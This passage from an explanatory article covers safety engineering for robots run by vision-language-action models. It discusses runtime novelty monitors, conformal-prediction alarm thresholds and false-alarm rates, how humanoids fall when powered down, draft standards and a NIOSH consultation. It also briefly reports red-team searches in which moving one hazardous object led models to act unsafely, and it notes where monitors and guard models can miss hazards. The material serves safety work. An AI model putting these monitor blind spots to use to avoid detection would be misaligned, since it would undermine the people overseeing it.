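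Most workers mean no harm, and the danger in their requests comes from the robot's surroundings. In the RedVLA searches, moving one hazardous object was usually enough to make a model act unsafely. A model that refuses to throw a knife at somebody may still carry a knife blade-first through a doorway. Engineers therefore have to check the robot's movement as well as the model's verbal answer.

### Alarms for unfamiliar situations

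A runtime monitor tracks the robot at work and raises an alarm when the situation looks unfamiliar or a failure seems likely. It needs a signal that rises when something is wrong, whereas a safety filter needs a limit for each harm.

Engineers can train several copies of a model and treat large differences between their outputs as a warning, but Sinha and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for models of this size. Comparing the network's internal activity with its activity during familiar work takes less computation. A separate model can also examine the camera images for signs of failure, or forecast the result of the next action and check whether the forecast looks abnormal. Sirius-Fleet, which uses such forecasts, has the highest safety score in Kube and colleagues' assessment, but it meets only 22 per cent of the safety criteria.

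Engineers then have to decide how high the signal may rise before the alarm goes off. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Sinha and colleagues recommend for large models, sets the threshold from past runs. Suppose engineers record n successful runs and note the highest value of the signal in each. They sort these values from lowest to highest and use the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α)

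rounded up to a whole number, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th value. If the next successful run resembles the earlier ones, its value is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order. Only five of these are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. For a rate of one in 1,000, the engineers would need at least 999 runs.

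Engineers can use the method without knowing how the network works, which makes it attractive for learned controllers. But it limits only false alarms. The monitor's detection rate depends on the signal, and engineers can measure that rate only by testing the monitor on failures. The limit on false alarms is also no longer guaranteed if conditions change, for example when the workshop installs new lamps.

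False alarms add up quickly when failures are rare. Take a robot that completes 96 per cent of its tasks, and a monitor that detects 90 per cent of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show the proportions for 1,000 tasks:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 failures | 36 | 4 |
| 960 successes | 48 | 912 |

More than half of the 84 alarms are false. At one task a minute, an operator would face about 40 alarms per shift and might well start to dismiss them. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more failures through. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that ask for help too readily can overwhelm the people who supervise them.

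Even so, a novelty alarm comes closer than any limit on distance or force to stopping the arm from offering a worker the sharp edge of a plate before anyone has identified that hazard. If the arm had offered the uncut side in all 99 recorded runs and then turned a plate round, the alarm signal could rise even though nobody had listed sharp edges as a hazard. This works only if the signal reflects the angle of the plate and the behaviour is new. If the arm had offered the sharp edge throughout the recorded runs to workers wearing thick gloves, the engineers would have counted those runs as successes, and the monitor would treat the sharp edge as normal.

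The alarm must also come early enough. A plate takes about 0.43 s to fall 0.9 m from the gripper to the floor, so an alarm triggered by the fall would hardly help. The monitor would have to detect the weak grip before the gripper opened, and the robot would then need a safe way to respond.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

The safe response for a robot arm on a bench is usually to stop and hold the load. But a humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls when an emergency stop cuts their power.

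A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m as it falls releases about 550 joules, roughly a thousand times what the contact limits allow hand tissue to absorb. Much of that energy would go into the floor and the robot, but a small part is enough to injure somebody.

The robot also needs clear space around it when it falls. If it is 1.7 m tall and topples like a rigid pole from a lean of 5 degrees, it takes about 1.2 s to reach the ground. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers almost 2 m in that time, and the fallen robot covers another 1.7 m, so it would have to lose power while the person was still about 3.7 m away. The arm in the earlier ISO 10218 example needed only 1.04 m. A scanner that cut the power when somebody came within a metre would make the robot fall while that person was close enough to be hit.

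A humanoid therefore needs a safe state that it can reach and hold under power, such as standing still, kneeling or sitting down. The motors, sensors and software that keep it balanced then become part of the safety function. If engineers trained the balance software on data, they face the problem of proving how rarely it fails, and in Europe the special rules for learned safety components may apply.

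Engineers could separate the balance software from the model that controls the hands, but the two would still affect each other. When the 70 kg robot holds a 10 kg part 0.8 m in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by

10 × 0.8 / 80 = 0.10 m

With a 15 kg part, it moves by 0.14 m. If the toes reach only 0.12 m forward, the robot has to lean back, take a step or drop the part. A vision-language-action model that has learned to reach further than expected could put the robot in a position from which its balance software can't recover. A limit on load and reach would prevent this particular fall, whatever the reason for the movement.

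ISO 25785-1, the safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, is still in draft. Until it is finished, manufacturers and integrators have no agreed standard for how such a robot should stop near people, so each has to justify its own solution.

American authorities are at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches workplace hazards, asked the public which research on humanoid robots should come first. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the eight questions. Some concern the tasks these robots could do, how their risks compare with those of other robots, and how they affect workers' trust and workload. NIOSH also asks which hazards, safety controls and design features should have priority, and what tests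 would show how safe the robots are in realistic conditions.

The institute is asking because experience with fixed robots may not fully apply to humanoids, which may combine walking, handling objects, switching between remote and autonomous operation, and running software that changes after installation. The request proposes no rules. CDC, the public health agency that includes NIOSH, lists 22 February 2027 as the deadline for comments. Factories are already trying out humanoids, before the request has produced any answers about how to test them.

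### Guarding the model or assuring it

Engineers disagree about how much they need to know about the model itself. Some think certified limits on distance, speed, force and working area are enough, because these limits hold whatever the network does. The speed at which models change is a strong argument for this view. DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeds 30 to 100 per cent more often than its earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, across more than 200 real tasks. A model that performs so differently also behaves differently, so much of the evidence about the old model no longer applies. A test long enough to show a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours could easily take longer than the model stays in use. Evidence about an independent scanner and stop circuit still applies after every model update.

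The opposite view is that limits cover only the harms someone has expressed as a measurement. The solvent beside the welder, for example, breaks none of them. Sinha and colleagues argue that a guard that could catch such cases would need an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's range of tasks. That guard would probably be another large learned model, which engineers would also have to assure. If both models were trained on similar data, they might overlook the same hazards.

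The evidence required of the model depends on which harms the guard doesn't prevent. For a fixed arm that moves blunt plastic parts behind a scanner, the remaining harms are few and mostly minor, so a few thousand monitored runs, with a person checking the results, may be enough evidence. For a humanoid that carries sharp or hot objects among people and takes instructions from anyone, the guard prevents much less, and cutting the power is itself a hazard. It isn't clear that any available test of the model could compensate for that.

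A cautious factory can start with the easier case and widen it gradually. It could limit a humanoid to handling brackets and following a fixed set of instructions, and keep people out of the area where it could fall. The factory would need evidence about the robot's balance and stopping before letting workers into that area, and evidence about how well the model interprets context before adding new objects or free-form requests. If it made both changes at once, it could not tell which of them had caused a new problem.
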